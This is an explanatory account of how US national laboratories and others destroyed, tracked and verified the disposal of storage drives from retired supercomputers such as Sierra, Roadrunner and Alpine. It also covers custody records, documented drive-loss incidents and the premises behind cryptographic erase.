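The terms can also depend on the purchase order. *TB 11-7010-293-15*, an undated warranty bulletin for equipment supported by the reseller GTSI, let customers keep failed secure drives for destruction if they had bought the system under certain orders. GTSI first required diagnostics to confirm the failure, which gave it some protection against false claims for drives it would not receive. Staff handling drives from several purchases would have had to check which order each came from.

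The customer pays for the missing drives either way, as a charge per drive or as part of the support price. Suppose each replacement costs $300. For a file system with Sequoia's 23,040 disks and a failure rate of 1 percent, the annual cost would be

23,040 × 0.01 × $300 ≈ $69,000,

or $138,000 at 2 percent. A retention contract saves money only if it costs less than that, although it also protects the laboratory against a bad batch. Hewlett Packard Enterprise sells its options for three, four or five years, while Sequoia ran for eight. A laboratory would therefore need to extend the coverage or start buying replacements just as the drives got old.

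The vendor also loses the chance to take the failed drive apart. An engineer who opens returned drives can tell whether a batch has contaminated platters, weak motors or a firmware fault, and can correct the design. When the laboratory keeps the drives, the engineer has only the label details and any error logs the laboratory can release, and staff may have to review logs from a classified system first. Los Alamos has requested a way to track failures and replacements over ATS-5's lifetime, which would at least show which models fail and when. The vendor can also study drives of the same model from customers with unclassified systems, so the loss is probably most serious for custom parts that only the laboratories use.

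## How Roadrunner, Sequoia and Sierra were dismantled

A laboratory removes failed drives from a supercomputer a few at a time, but at retirement it has to dispose of everything else within months. The best-documented retirement of a classified machine is that of Sierra, which Livermore shut down in 2025. Most of the details come from a WIRED report. Infobae's *Sierra, la supercomputadora que marcó una etapa en la seguridad nuclear estadounidense* (2026) and SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating* both retell that report, so they don't independently confirm it.

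### Sierra, 2025

Sierra ran nuclear weapons simulations for seven years. It was once the second-fastest computer in the world and still ranked 23rd when Livermore retired it. By then Livermore was also running its successor, El Capitan, which was about 19 times as fast. IBM and Nvidia no longer made Sierra's processors, and its version of Linux no longer received updates.

Livermore retired the computer before its disks. According to LLNL's *Bulletin 590*, a notice to the laboratory's users, Sierra would stop at 8 a.m. on 30 September and its file system at 8 a.m. on 3 November. That gave users 34 days to copy whatever they wanted to keep to another file system or to the tape archive, through a separate cluster that could still read Sierra's disks. The laboratory left this job entirely to them. On 14 October Gonsiorowski (2025), in *LC User Meeting*, was still urging users to move their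 data as soon as possible. (Infobae dates Sierra's last jobs to October, but Gonsiorowski's slides list the machine as already retired.)

When the file system closed, its disks still held the originals of files that users had copied elsewhere, as well as everything they had abandoned. Two other computers, Tron and Vertex, had apparently used the same file system, so the disks could also hold data from those machines.

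Work on the hardware began with an order to stop installing spare parts. Spares kept out of a classified machine don't pick up classified data, so the order also limited how much staff would have to destroy. Staff then switched off the compute nodes in stages, shut down the management systems and drained the cooling system, which had circulated thousands of liters of water a minute.

The table compares what happened to each part, according to Infobae, with NSA's 2026 rules.

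| Part of Sierra | Livermore's treatment | NSA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium batteries | Removed and sent to specialist recyclers | Remove before the one-hour wait for volatile memory |
| Boards and processors | Shredded | Cut the power to volatile memory; destroy non-volatile chips like flash |
| Flash memory | Ground to powder | Grind in an approved machine or burn above 500 °C |
| Hard disks | Degaussed | Degauss and bend, grind in an approved machine, or burn above 670 °C |
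| Cooling equipment and earthquake-resistant bases | Kept for possible reuse | None |

NSA issued its manual in February 2026, so Livermore may have processed many of these parts under older rules.

The treatment of the hard disks is the least certain part of this account. Infobae mentions a special degausser but no bending, and SlashGear doesn't cover the disks. Degaussing would also have been the wrong method for any replacement disks with heat-assisted recording, which Livermore could have installed in Sierra's last years. But a short news article can easily leave out a bending or sorting step, so the omission is weak evidence that the laboratory skipped one.

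SlashGear reports that staff removed the lithium batteries by hand. Lithium batteries can catch fire in a shredder, and shredded circuit boards sent for recycling are exempt from federal hazardous-waste regulations only if they contain no lithium batteries.

Infobae lists the racks among the parts shredded to prevent data recovery. But a steel frame can't hold data, so the racks were probably just scrap metal.

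### Roadrunner, 2013

Los Alamos switched off Roadrunner on 31 March 2013, five years after it became the first computer to perform a million billion calculations per second. Paul Henning, of the laboratory's computational physics division, told HPCwire that Los Alamos had decided at the time of purchase how long it would run the machine. IBM's support contract had run out, and the company no longer made the Cell processor, the chip that did most of Roadrunner's calculations.

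The day after the shutdown, a laboratory spokesman told Ars Technica that most of the computing hardware "will be destroyed by shredding" because Roadrunner had run classified calculations for many years. Los Alamos would keep a few items for historical purposes. Ars Technica also asked whether the laboratory could destroy the memory and storage but not the processors, but had not received an answer when it published.

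The spokesman was describing a plan, and there seems to be no later public report that Los Alamos carried it out. The laboratory's announcement, published in the Los Alamos Daily Post as *LANL*, mentions dismantling but not shredding. According to the announcement, the shredding could not start at once because researchers first had about a month to use the machine for experiments on memory compression and data routing, which they could not do while it was running weapons calculations.

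Los Alamos also examines the hardware of every system it retires. Henning described a post-mortem that covers the memory, the operating system and the physical condition after years of heat and wear. The findings help the lab choose its next machine, but more people handle some parts before staff destroy them.

Press reports greatly exaggerated the amount of storage. Ars Technica gave Roadrunner 1.1 million terabytes, which is 20 times the usable capacity of Sequoia's disks and more than 700 times the 1.5 PB in Network Computing's *Petaflop Supercomputer's Storage Exposed* (2008). With 2 TB disks, it would have required

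1,100,000 TB ÷ 2 TB = 550,000 disks.

At Sequoia's 480 disks per rack, these disks would have filled about 1,150 racks, but Roadrunner had 296 racks in total. Somebody probably wrote terabytes instead of gigabytes, since 1.1 million gigabytes is 1.1 PB, close to the 2008 figure.

Roadrunner's disks may have stayed in use after the computer was gone. insideHPC's *Panasas and RoadRunner* (2008) quotes Gary Grider, a manager of high-performance computing at Los Alamos, on a plan to connect the machine to a file system shared by all the laboratory's supercomputers. Los Alamos had installed more than 2 PB of this storage, made by Panasas. After the shutdown, the laboratory moved Roadrunner's work to Cielo, another supercomputer in the same space, where users would have needed their old files. If Cielo took over the disks, they were due for destruction some years later and held data from several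 machines. A 2013 statement about shredding Roadrunner's "computing hardware" would not have covered them.

### What is known about Sequoia's disks

Much less is public about the end of Sequoia. HPCwire reported in 2020 that Livermore would dismantle it over "the first few months" of that year. It had finished moving to classified work by April 2013, according to R&D World's *NNSA Sequoia Supercomputer Transitions to Classified Work* (2013), so its disks could have collected classified data for almost seven years.

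No public source seems to record how or when Livermore destroyed those disks, or how many it counted. The laboratory doesn't usually publish such details, so their absence is not a sign that anything went wrong. Its article on the retirement of an earlier weapons computer, LLNL's *Purple supercomputer fades to black*, describes the speeches and a farewell video but doesn't mention disposal.

The likeliest outcome is that Livermore degaussed the disks and then bent or ground them. The laboratory had degaussed even unclassified drives before salvage in 2005, and it degaussed Sierra's. If loading, degaussing and bending took one minute per disk, one technician could process all 23,040 in

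23,040 ÷ 60 = 384 hours,

or just under ten 40-hour weeks. The job would have fitted into the few months that Livermore planned for the dismantling. The laboratory could also have kept the file system running for other computers and destroyed its disks later.

### Alpine and Atlas at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge National Laboratory has published much more about its unclassified file systems. When it dismantled Alpine in 2024, staff pulled out each of the 32,494 drives by hand, put them in locked bins and took them to a secure location. There, a technician fed them into a mobile shredder from a local company, according to OLCF (the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs the laboratory's open supercomputers). The machine stands waist-high and tears drives apart between counter-rotating metal teeth. At ten seconds per drive, Alpine would take

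32,494 × 10 s = 324,940 s, or about 90 hours.

The whole project took a little under two months and included about 10,000 drives from other systems, which added another 28 hours of shredding. At the shredder's theoretical maximum of 3,500 drives a day, the technician could have shredded all the drives in the project in about 12 days. Most of the effort probably went into removing and moving the drives. If pulling out each drive took two minutes, for example, that step alone would have taken about 1,400 hours of work.

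In 2019 Oak Ridge spent nine months on Atlas, an older file system with about 20,000 drives, at a rate of roughly 2,200 drives a month. The rate for Alpine in 2024 was more than 21,000 a month, and the work cost much less. The laboratory had done everything on Atlas itself but hired an outside company for Alpine. The experience gave Oak Ridge a reason to buy its own shredder, because shredding on site should save money in the long run and improve security. The laboratory seems to have needed the right machine more than a contractor's staff.

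Alpine's shredder was much too coarse for classified disks. It left irregular strips a few inches in size, while NSA's 2014 manual required 2 mm particles. Paul Abston, who leads infrastructure operations at Oak Ridge's computing center, correctly said that nobody could rebuild the strips into a working drive, but an attacker with a magnetic force microscope wouldn't need one. A square inch of a modern platter can hold about 125 GB on each side. Few people would go to the trouble of recovering unclassified research data from strips, so coarse shredding was a reasonable choice for Oak Ridge. A weapons laboratory could use the same kind of machine after degaussing, since shredding also bends the platters.

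### Machines that somebody else could use

Los Alamos also had Cerrillos, a smaller, unclassified machine with the same architecture as Roadrunner, and took both offline in the same year. It lent 448 of Cerrillos's blades (thin plug-in computers) to Carnegie Mellon University for at least two years. The university's *New Computing Cluster at Carnegie Mellon Traces Lineage to Los Alamos' Roadrunner* (2014) describes how researchers there built them into a teaching and research cluster. Roadrunner's blades were just as useful, so the main difference was that they had been used for classified work.

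The university bought more than 400 new disks for the cluster. PRObE, a related reuse program run by the New Mexico Consortium, worked under the same restriction. Andree Jacobson, the consortium's chief information officer, told Route Fifty in 2015 that the program could never receive hard drives, flash memory or any other part that had stored data. It did accept processors, memory and motherboards. This is close to the distinction between volatile and non-volatile parts in Livermore's contract terms, except that motherboards also carry some non-volatile chips.

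Putting new disks in old machines takes a lot of work. Jacobson gave the example of a computer with 4,000 nodes. If each one takes five minutes, the job requires

4,000 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 333 hours.

He said rebuilding a machine took two or three months in all, partly because old hardware is unreliable and partly because cables may not fit the new room.

Most supercomputers don't get a second owner, even if they held no classified data. Jeff Broughton of the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center, another Department of Energy facility, explained the usual steps to Route Fifty. An agency first tries to trade in the old machine to the new machine's vendor, which may want it for spare parts. If that fails, the agency reuses what it can and offers the rest to other federal agencies, then to state and local governments, and finally to the public. Moving and reinstalling the machine can cost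 a new owner as much as $400,000. If nobody wants it, it usually goes to a shredder.

Oak Ridge's Titan shows why so few institutions take retired supercomputers. It was still the world's 12th most powerful computer when the laboratory retired it in August 2019. But it needed three cooling systems and 4 to 6 megawatts of power, according to OLCF's *Big Iron Afterlife* (2020). Few institutions could supply that, and a handful of its 200 cabinets would have been slower than one new cabinet. Infobae notes that some other supercomputers have gone to museums, new institutions or government auctions, but most end up as scrap.

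Titan's manufacturer, Cray, took the machine back. An outside company first spent three days removing more than 10,000 pounds of refrigerant. Eight Cray employees then needed 23 days to pack 430,000 pounds of equipment, which filled 15 trucks bound for a recycling plant in Dallas. Workers there took the cabinets apart by hand and sorted the parts by material.

The recycler sold Titan's memory for reuse but shredded the circuit boards, CPUs and most of the GPUs to recover their precious metals. The CPUs had no resale value, and the GPUs' custom packaging made them too expensive to remove and sell. Cray kept some GPUs as spares for another machine.

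Judging by Titan's fate, a recycler would probably have shredded Sierra's boards even if the machine had never done classified work. The security rules may have made more difference to the memory modules, which Livermore might otherwise have sold, and to the order of the work, since staff had to deal with any data before the metal could go to a refiner.

### What happens to the debris

Shredded electronics are worth some money. Titan's gold and platinum brought in a small profit. The remains of Alpine, whose drives weighed about 20 tons, went to Oak Ridge's metal recycling program, which pays its income into the laboratory's budget. A weapons laboratory can sell such debris only after someone has decided that it is no longer classified, and the income is likely to be small compared with the cost of guarding and destroying the drives.

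Some of the debris may also be toxic. *Hard Drive Sampling Events* (Gonzales and Stockham, 2016) describes how Sandia tested several kinds of equipment with the standard US leaching test, which simulates water seeping through a landfill. Staff shredded unclassified samples until the pieces passed through a 9.5 mm sieve. A laboratory then soaked the pieces in a mild acid and measured the metals that dissolved. The waste is legally hazardous if the liquid contains too much of certain metals, and the limit for lead is 5 mg per liter.

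In the first round, in 2014, flash drives, memory boards and handheld organizers all exceeded the lead limit. The result is more informative for memory boards because Sandia used 69 of them from 21 manufacturers, while the 87 flash drives came from only two. The slides list flash drives separately from USB sticks. Sandia took only two 100-gram samples of each type of equipment. The lead probably came from solder, which many manufacturers have since changed, so a board made today might pass.

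Sandia decided that the first round had included too few hard drives and repeated the test in 2016 with 53 desktop drives and 41 laptop drives. Both sets passed easily. The desktop drives released 0.5 mg of lead per liter, a tenth of the limit, and the laptop drives released 0.1 mg (the slides omit the unit, but mg per liter is the usual one). Gonzales and Stockham suggest that Sandia's policy of buying greener computers helped, but it can't be the whole explanation because it began in fiscal year 2007 and some of the desktop drives dated from 2000.

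Hazardous classified drives had to be macroencapsulated, or sealed in a jacket that keeps water out. The result meant that Sandia no longer had to do this for ordinary hard drives, and it could also dispose of classified drives from its sites outside New Mexico. The tests suggest that a retired supercomputer's disks are simpler to dispose of than its circuit boards, although the boards hold much less data.

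According to Gonzales and Stockham, Sandia could send its classified drives for burial instead of destroying them. The burial site was a disposal cell for classified waste at the Nevada National Security Site, where the United States used to test nuclear weapons. The site did not accept drives with sensitive but unclassified information, so Sandia had to burn those in an incinerator while someone watched. Sandia wanted permission to bury them too, and had already tried to add them as filler to shipments of classified drives, but the reviewers refused.

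The slides don't mention whether staff degaussed the classified drives before burial. If they did not, the data could remain readable for decades, and their security would depend on guards and on how hard it would be to dig up the right drive. Because Restricted Data are never automatically declassified, the government would have to guard the site for as long as anyone could read the drives.

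## Proving that every drive was destroyed

A destruction method protects a laboratory only if staff apply it to every drive. They can check that the method works by testing a degausser before each session and inspecting the debris from a shredder, but they need records to show that they missed no drive. An overlooked drive still has all its data, and whoever finds it needs only a cable to read it. In the failures that have become public, somebody lost a drive, sold it or recorded it wrongly, and nobody had to defeat the destruction method.

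### Chain of custody

A chain of custody is an unbroken record of where an item has been and who was responsible for it. For a supercomputer's drives it starts with a list of serial numbers. At any time, the list should satisfy

drives ever installed = drives in service + drives in storage + drives destroyed.

At a failure rate of 1 percent a year, Sequoia's list would have grown to 24,653 disks over seven years. If the right-hand side came to 24,652, either a disk was missing or the list contained a mistake. By comparison, all of Livermore had about 15,000 pieces of classified removable media in March 2003, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General.

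Counting the same number of drives removed and destroyed doesn't prove that every drive was destroyed, because a stray drive from another machine can make up for a missing one. Staff have to match the serial numbers one by one before grinding, since nobody can read a serial number from 2 mm particles. Weighing the debris can't replace this check, because a scale accurate to 0.1 percent could fail to detect that 32 of the drives from Oak Ridge's Alpine storage system were missing.

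The list also has to cover drives rather than computers. In 2024, auditors found that the FBI put asset tags on its computers but not on the storage devices inside them (Tom's Hardware, *Inspector General points out serious security gaps*). The FBI therefore had trouble accounting for a drive once someone had removed it. Some of these devices held classified information, and they sat for long periods on poorly guarded pallets at the FBI's destruction site (SecurityWeek, *FBI Fails to Secure Sensitive Storage Media Destined for Destruction, Audit Reveals*).

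In its 2004 notice, the Department of Energy required whoever cleared or sanitized a piece of equipment to attach a signed and dated label describing it and certifying the work. The organization also had to record the same details separately and keep that record for at least five years. The separate record matters because the label leaves with the equipment. In 2007, the department's chief information officer required staff to track each item of classified media until they destroyed it, and to document the destruction (Department of Energy).

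A signature identifies who to ask about the work, but it doesn't prove that the work was done. In August 2005 an employee of an Albuquerque television station bought a used Los Alamos computer, an Apple, at auction. A sticker on it read "HARD DRIVE REMOVED", and a worker at the laboratory's disposal subcontractor had initialed a spreadsheet saying the same, but the drive was still inside and held unclassified laboratory documents. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Internal Controls for Excessing and Surplusing Unclassified Computers* (2006) traces how this happened. A Los Alamos form indicated that an official had sanitized the computer, but he had no specific memory of doing so, and the certifying signatures were blank. The subcontractor's worker said his initials could mean either that he had removed the drive or that it was already gone when he looked. Los Alamos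 had disposed of seven other computers at the same time, and the inspectors could not find out whether their drives had been removed because the buyers already had them.

A second person can catch such mistakes only by reading the serial number from the drive itself, comparing it with the list and watching the drive go into the machine. A witness who instead signs a completed list at the end of the day approves any errors it contains.

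### What a sample can find

DOE's 2004 notice also required checks on overwritten unclassified drives before disposal, donation or transfer within the department. Trained staff who had not done the overwriting had to examine a random sample of at least 10 percent of the drives. DOE's forensics laboratory would help with verification free of charge. The 2007 requirements raised the sample to 20 percent of purged media, which still had to be checked by people who had not done the purging.

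If a batch contains k drives that staff forgot to wipe, and the checkers examine a fraction f of the batch at random, the chance that they miss all k is about

(1 − f)ᵏ.

| Unwiped drives in a large batch | Chance that a 10 percent sample misses all of them | Chance that a 20 percent sample misses all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 percent | 80 percent |
| 5 | 59 percent | 33 percent |
| 10 | 35 percent | 11 percent |
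| 20 | 12 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 50 | 0.5 percent | 0.001 percent |

Sampling is good at detecting a method that fails regularly. If faulty software left data on 1 percent of a batch the size of Sequoia's disks, 230 drives would be bad, and a 20 percent sample would almost certainly include some of them. Sampling is poor at finding a single oversight, because the chance of catching one unwiped drive equals the fraction examined. To be 99 percent sure of catching it, checkers would have to examine 99 percent of the drives, and examining them all would take little more work.

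A small chance of missing one drive may be acceptable for an office computer that holds budget files, but not for weapon data, because a single disk can hold so much of it. Sampling also can't detect a stolen drive, because the checkers draw their sample from the drives in front of them. Even checking every drive present would miss the theft. Only a comparison with the original list of serial numbers can reveal the loss, so proving destruction requires accounting for every drive on that list.

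### Drives that went missing, and disks that never existed

The best-known loss at a weapons laboratory involved two drives still in use. They belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which responds to nuclear terrorism and accidents, and held information on how to disable nuclear weapons. On 7 May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos, staff went to move the drives to a fireproof vault and found them missing. The laboratory's director did not learn of this until 1 June, according to *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000), a review for the president and the energy secretary. On 16 June investigators found both drives behind a photocopier in an area they had already searched (Route Fifty, *Top officials promise to solve mystery of disappearing, reappearing drives*, 2000).

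Weak inventory control made the loss hard to date. The last full inventory had been in January, and the FBI suspected that the drives had been missing since late March. Officials at first reported an inventory on 7 April, but an unnamed official told the Los Angeles Times that the drives had vanished before then (*Los Alamos Lab Probe Focuses on 3 Scientists*, 2000). If so, whoever took the April inventory had recorded two missing drives as present. Twenty-six people could enter the vault freely (Route Fifty, *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says*, 2000), and no rule required them to sign the drives out (Cole, *Intelligence*, 2000).

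The FBI closed its case without establishing who was responsible. According to IT World Canada, it found no evidence that anyone had compromised the data, but the director had acknowledged that somebody could have taken the drives home and copied them. Baker and Hamilton could not determine whether the drives had been lost, misplaced or stolen. They also examined the underlying causes, which the American Institute of Physics summarized as confusion over authority and responsibility, and frequent, inconsistent changes to procedure.

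Four years later, in July 2004, Los Alamos reported two classified disks missing that had never existed. On 23 July the Department of Energy (DOE, 2004) ordered every site that used classified hard drives or disks to stop those operations and improve its procedures. The shutdown idled about 12,000 workers at Los Alamos (CBS News, *'Missing' Nuke Disks Never Existed*). DOE and the FBI investigated separately, and both concluded that staff had entered bar codes in the inventory for disks they expected to make but never made (Mason, *'Missing' top-secret Los Alamos disks never existed*).

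The University of California, which ran the laboratory, received $2.9 million of a possible $8.7 million in management fees for the year. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Imposes Major Fee Penalty* (2005) shows that the cut also punished serious safety lapses, so the two bar codes account for only part of it. But a laboratory with reliable records could have settled the matter in an afternoon. The practical remedy is to create each inventory entry by scanning the disk itself, so that no disk can be listed before it exists.

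Full counts turned up other discrepancies that year. In May, Los Alamos staff repeating an inventory could not find a storage device due for destruction (Benke, 2004, *Lab says missing classified data no threat to security*). A wall-to-wall inventory at Sandia found that one floppy disk was missing (Sandia National Laboratories, *Sandia Labs searches for missing floppy disk*). A 20 percent sample would probably have missed this. In August, an inventory at federal offices in Albuquerque found a discrepancy involving three electronic copies of one classified document (National Nuclear Security Administration, 2004).

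A false record of disposal is harder to detect than a false record of creation, because nobody looks for an item that has supposedly left. In 2007 Los Alamos prepared papers, with photographs and dimensions, for shipping a classified item to Nevada. The item was a piece of nuclear weapon material, not a drive. In December 2012 employees in Nevada noticed that the contents of the shipment didn't match the papers, and concluded that the item had never left Los Alamos. The laboratory thought somebody had most likely destroyed it by an approved method. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2015) disagreed that the risk was low. Security at the item's last known location had been relaxed in April 2006, after which guards no longer searched people leaving, and 39 people had access. The agency imposed a penalty of $192,500, and the item's fate was still unknown.

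The laboratory had argued that the item was exempt from formal accountability, the stricter tracking that applied to Top Secret material and some other categories. This was correct, because the item was classified only as Secret, but the agency replied that the laboratory still had to control it. A Secret hard disk could also be exempt from formal accountability and still have to be controlled. If staff mark a batch of disks as destroyed by copying serial numbers from a packing list, a disk left behind in a rack is recorded as destroyed while it is still readable.

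### Failures at disposal

The Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Inspector General's *Excessing of Computers Used for Unclassified Controlled Information* (March 2007) examined how Lawrence Livermore disposed of its unclassified computers. The laboratory had about 23,000 computers and got rid of roughly 5,300 a year. The report found that Livermore was following its own rules, but that these fell short of DOE's. Staff did not always check fax machines and copiers for built-in memory. They often overwrote drives once instead of three times before giving them to new users in the laboratory, and many departments kept no record of which drives they had wiped.

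The cause was mostly administrative. DOE had issued its policy in February 2004, but NNSA wanted to write its own version first, and nearly two and a half years passed before Livermore had to comply with either. Livermore's federal overseers said NNSA had told them to wait, but the NNSA official involved denied giving that instruction. The inspectors recommended that NNSA find out why this had happened and apply the rules everywhere. NNSA promised some corrective action without clearly accepting the recommendations.

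The missing records were a more serious fault than the single overwrites, because without records nobody could show that staff had overwritten a particular drive at all. The report does not describe any leak from Livermore. Another DOE site, Idaho National Laboratory, did release data when it sold a computer containing personal information at a public auction in October 2004, according to Route Fifty's *Auditors rap DOE's computer disposal methods* (2007).

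Inspectors reported in August 2006 that Sandia had degaussed classified drives but not destroyed them as DOE required. They also found that the laboratory had kept no proper audit trail, had used an outside facility without approval, and had not made sure that the person doing the destruction had the right clearance. According to Route Fifty's *Energy, NNSA disagree over security practices* (2006), an NNSA official replied that drives were no longer classified after degaussing, so nobody had to account for them, and he saw no need for further action.

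He may well have been right about the physics, at least for the ordinary disks of the time. But his policy ended the tracking just when a mistake was hardest to see. If a technician skipped one drive in a batch, it would look the same as the others and leave with them, and nobody would check serial numbers at the destination.

Sandia was still having repeated incidents with classified computers in the 2020s, across several parts of the laboratory, according to a lesson it published in December 2024. Most happened while staff were disposing of computers or preparing them for reuse, and two happened during moves between locations. The lesson, reproduced in *Lessons Learned* (Napier-Sewell, 2024), gives the main cause as untrained people doing critical tasks, such as removing classified hard drives. Responsibility for a computer also passed between several programs during its life, and the handovers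 were unclear.

Sandia drew up 13 corrective actions, including new training and a single process for clearing and sanitizing classified computers. It counted six incidents that the new process had prevented, and no repeats since the changes. That is encouraging, but the lesson doesn't give the number of earlier incidents or the length of time without one, so it is hard to judge how much the changes helped.

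Commercial companies have made more expensive mistakes. In 2016 Morgan Stanley, a US bank, closed two data centers and hired a moving company to dispose of the equipment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in a September 2022 order that the moving company had no experience in destroying data. The moving company sold thousands of the bank's devices to a third party, and some ended up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them. The bank recovered some devices but not the vast majority. When it separately replaced servers at local offices, it could not account for 42 of them. Those servers had built-in encryption, but the bank had left it off for years.

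Morgan Stanley paid the SEC $35 million without admitting or denying the findings. It had already paid $60 million in October 2020 to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. That regulator criticized the bank for poor oversight of its contractors and for failing to keep an adequate inventory of the customer data on the devices. With a list of serial numbers, the bank could have demanded proof of destruction for each drive and noticed within weeks that it was missing.

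Even competent outside contractors add a further risk. *Audits show ITAD weakness in federal agencies* (Staub, 2025) covers a criminal case involving a former employee of the disposal company Wisetek over the theft of devices during federal disposal jobs. A laboratory that destroys its drives on site has fewer handovers to record.

### Proofs of secure erasure

All these checks depend on people, and computer scientists have looked for a way to get the evidence from the device itself. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) proposed one for small devices, such as sensors, whose owner may suspect they are running hostile software. Such software could falsely report that it had erased itself.

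The owner's computer, called the verifier, sends the device a random string as long as the device's entire writable memory. A device that follows the protocol overwrites its previous contents with the string. It then returns a short code calculated from the whole string, using the last part of the string as the key. Since the key arrives last, the device can't calculate the code as the string comes in and discard the earlier parts. The verifier makes the same calculation and compares the results.

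The string has to be random because a device could pretend to store a regular pattern. If the verifier sent only zeros, the device could remember "all zeros" in a few bytes and keep its old data. Random data can't be compressed in this way. A device that secretly keeps s bits of old data has no room for s bits of the string and has to guess them, with a chance of about

1 in 2ˢ

of guessing right. Keeping even a 128-bit encryption key would therefore almost certainly spoil the answer.

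The proof depends on conditions that are easier to meet with a sensor than with a disk. The verifier has to know exactly how much memory the device has. At the proportions of spare flash that Wei and colleagues found, a 1 TB drive would have 60 to 250 GB in which malicious firmware could keep old data and still return the right answer. The device must also be cut off from other computers during the test, or it could send the string to another computer to do the calculation.

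Filling one of Sequoia's disks and reading it back would also take about 11 hours, twice as long as overwriting it once, and neither works on a failed disk. This check makes the most sense for equipment that somebody wants to reuse but doesn't trust.

Even a perfect proof of erasure covers only the memory of one device at one time. If somebody had copied the data to another drive the day before, the device would still overwrite its memory and return the same answer. A witnessed shredding has the same limitation. Evidence about copies has to come from other sources, such as logs of who read the data, limits on what can leave the network, and custody records for every medium that could have received it. At Los Alamos in 2000, investigators had both missing drives back but still could not rule out that somebody had a copy.

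## Erasing data by destroying its encryption key

A missing drive does little harm if nobody can decrypt it. Morgan Stanley would have faced far fewer questions from regulators if it had switched on the encryption built into the 42 servers it lost. Encryption also lets an owner erase a drive without overwriting its data. In cryptographic erase, the owner destroys every copy of the key, leaving only ciphertext, the encrypted form of the data, which looks like random numbers without the key.

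A cryptographic erase typically takes a fraction of a second, according to the July 2025 draft of NIST's current *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), while overwriting a large disk takes hours. A cryptographically erased drive still works, so someone else can use it. NIST counts cryptographic erase as a form of purging, but NSA's 2026 manual does not list it for any storage device.

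### Drives that encrypt, and computers that encrypt

A self-encrypting drive contains a circuit that encrypts data on the way to the platters or flash chips and decrypts it on the way back, using a media encryption key that the drive generates itself. The drives examined in Meijer and van Gastel's *Self-encrypting deception* (2019) encrypt everything even if the owner never sets a password. Anyone who plugs in a drive without a password can read it, because the drive decrypts the data automatically.

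If the owner does set a password, a well-designed drive derives a second key from it and uses that key to wrap (encrypt) the media key. When the drive starts up, the computer sends the password and the drive unwraps the media key. The owner can change the password without re-encrypting terabytes of data, since the drive only has to rewrap the media key.

To erase the drive, staff command it to destroy the media key and generate a new one. The old ciphertext stays in place, but the drive now decrypts it with the wrong key and returns nonsense. Destroying the wrapping key works too, as long as no unwrapped copy of the media key exists. A 2015 glossary for national security systems, reproduced in NIST's *CE*, mentioned only the media key, while NIST's 2025 definition covers any key that protects the data.

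A computer can instead encrypt data before sending it to the drive. The key stays in the computer's memory or on a separate key server, and the drive never receives it.

| | Drive encrypts, no password | Drive encrypts, computer supplies a password or wrapping key | Computer encrypts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the key to the data | On the drive | On the drive, wrapped | Off the drive |
| How staff erase the data | Send the drive a command | Send a command, or destroy the wrapping key | Destroy the computer's key |
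| If the drive has failed | Data may be recoverable | Safe if the wrapping is sound and the outside key is gone | Safe if the key is gone |

A self-encrypting drive with a failed controller can't carry out an erase command, but it still contains its media key, and someone who repairs the circuit board may be able to read everything. A laboratory that relied on the drives' own erase command would therefore still need a degausser or a furnace for many of the disks that fail in service.

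Encryption by the computer avoids this problem only if each disk has its own key. If one key protects a whole file system, staff can't destroy that key until they retire the file system. If a disk failed in the first year, anyone who obtained both the disk and the key could decrypt its data during the next six years.

### What has to be true for the data to be gone

The case for cryptographic erase rests on four premises:

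- The drive never held any of the sensitive data in unencrypted form.
- Nobody will break the cipher for as long as the data matter.
- No copy of the key survives.
- If the drive held the key, it really did destroy it when it reported success.

If any of these is false, the data may be recoverable from a drive that looks properly erased.

### Data written before encryption

Encryption doesn't protect data written before it was turned on. If an owner encrypts a flash drive that is already in use, the drive writes the encrypted version to new pages and may leave the originals in its spare area, where Wei and colleagues found stale copies of files. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against cryptographic erase if the owner stored sensitive data before enabling encryption and didn't sanitize the drive in between, or if the order of these steps is unknown.

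Self-encrypting drives largely avoid the problem because the owner can't turn the encryption off. Some areas may still be unencrypted, such as the space for programs that run before the owner enters a password. Chandramouli and Hibbard include a sample vendor statement for an imaginary disk that keeps its device logs after the erase. Such a disk would not meet NSA's requirement to remove activity logs.

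### How long the cipher will last

Cryptographic erase leaves the ciphertext on the drive, so a thief can keep it and wait for better methods of attack. The US government adopted the DES cipher in 1977, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in less than three days. A drive erased in 1980 by destroying its DES key would have been protected for 18 years, but Restricted Data can remain classified for much longer.

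DES had a 56-bit key, while AES, its replacement, has keys of 128 to 256 bits. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, reports that the final version of NIST's guideline requires a strength of at least 128 bits. A computer that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key. AES has been a standard since 2001, and nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher, though one could still be found.

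Large quantum computers would weaken AES without breaking it. An algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996 could find a 128-bit key in roughly 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. The steps have to run one after another, and at a billion per second they would take

2⁶⁴ ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 585 years.

The speed of the attack grows only with the square root of the number of machines, so ten thousand of them would still need about six years to find one key. A 256-bit key would require about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is infeasible, so it is the sensible choice for data that must stay secret indefinitely.

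Public-key encryption is much more vulnerable to quantum computers. Its common forms, RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, depend on problems that a large quantum computer could solve quickly with Shor's 1994 algorithm. Drives don't encrypt their contents this way, but a key server might use RSA to send a wrapping key or protect a backup of one. An attacker who recorded that message and later obtained the drive could use a quantum computer to decrypt both, even if the owner had deleted every copy of the key. Owners can avoid this risk by wrapping keys with AES or the quantum-resistant methods NIST standardized in 2024.

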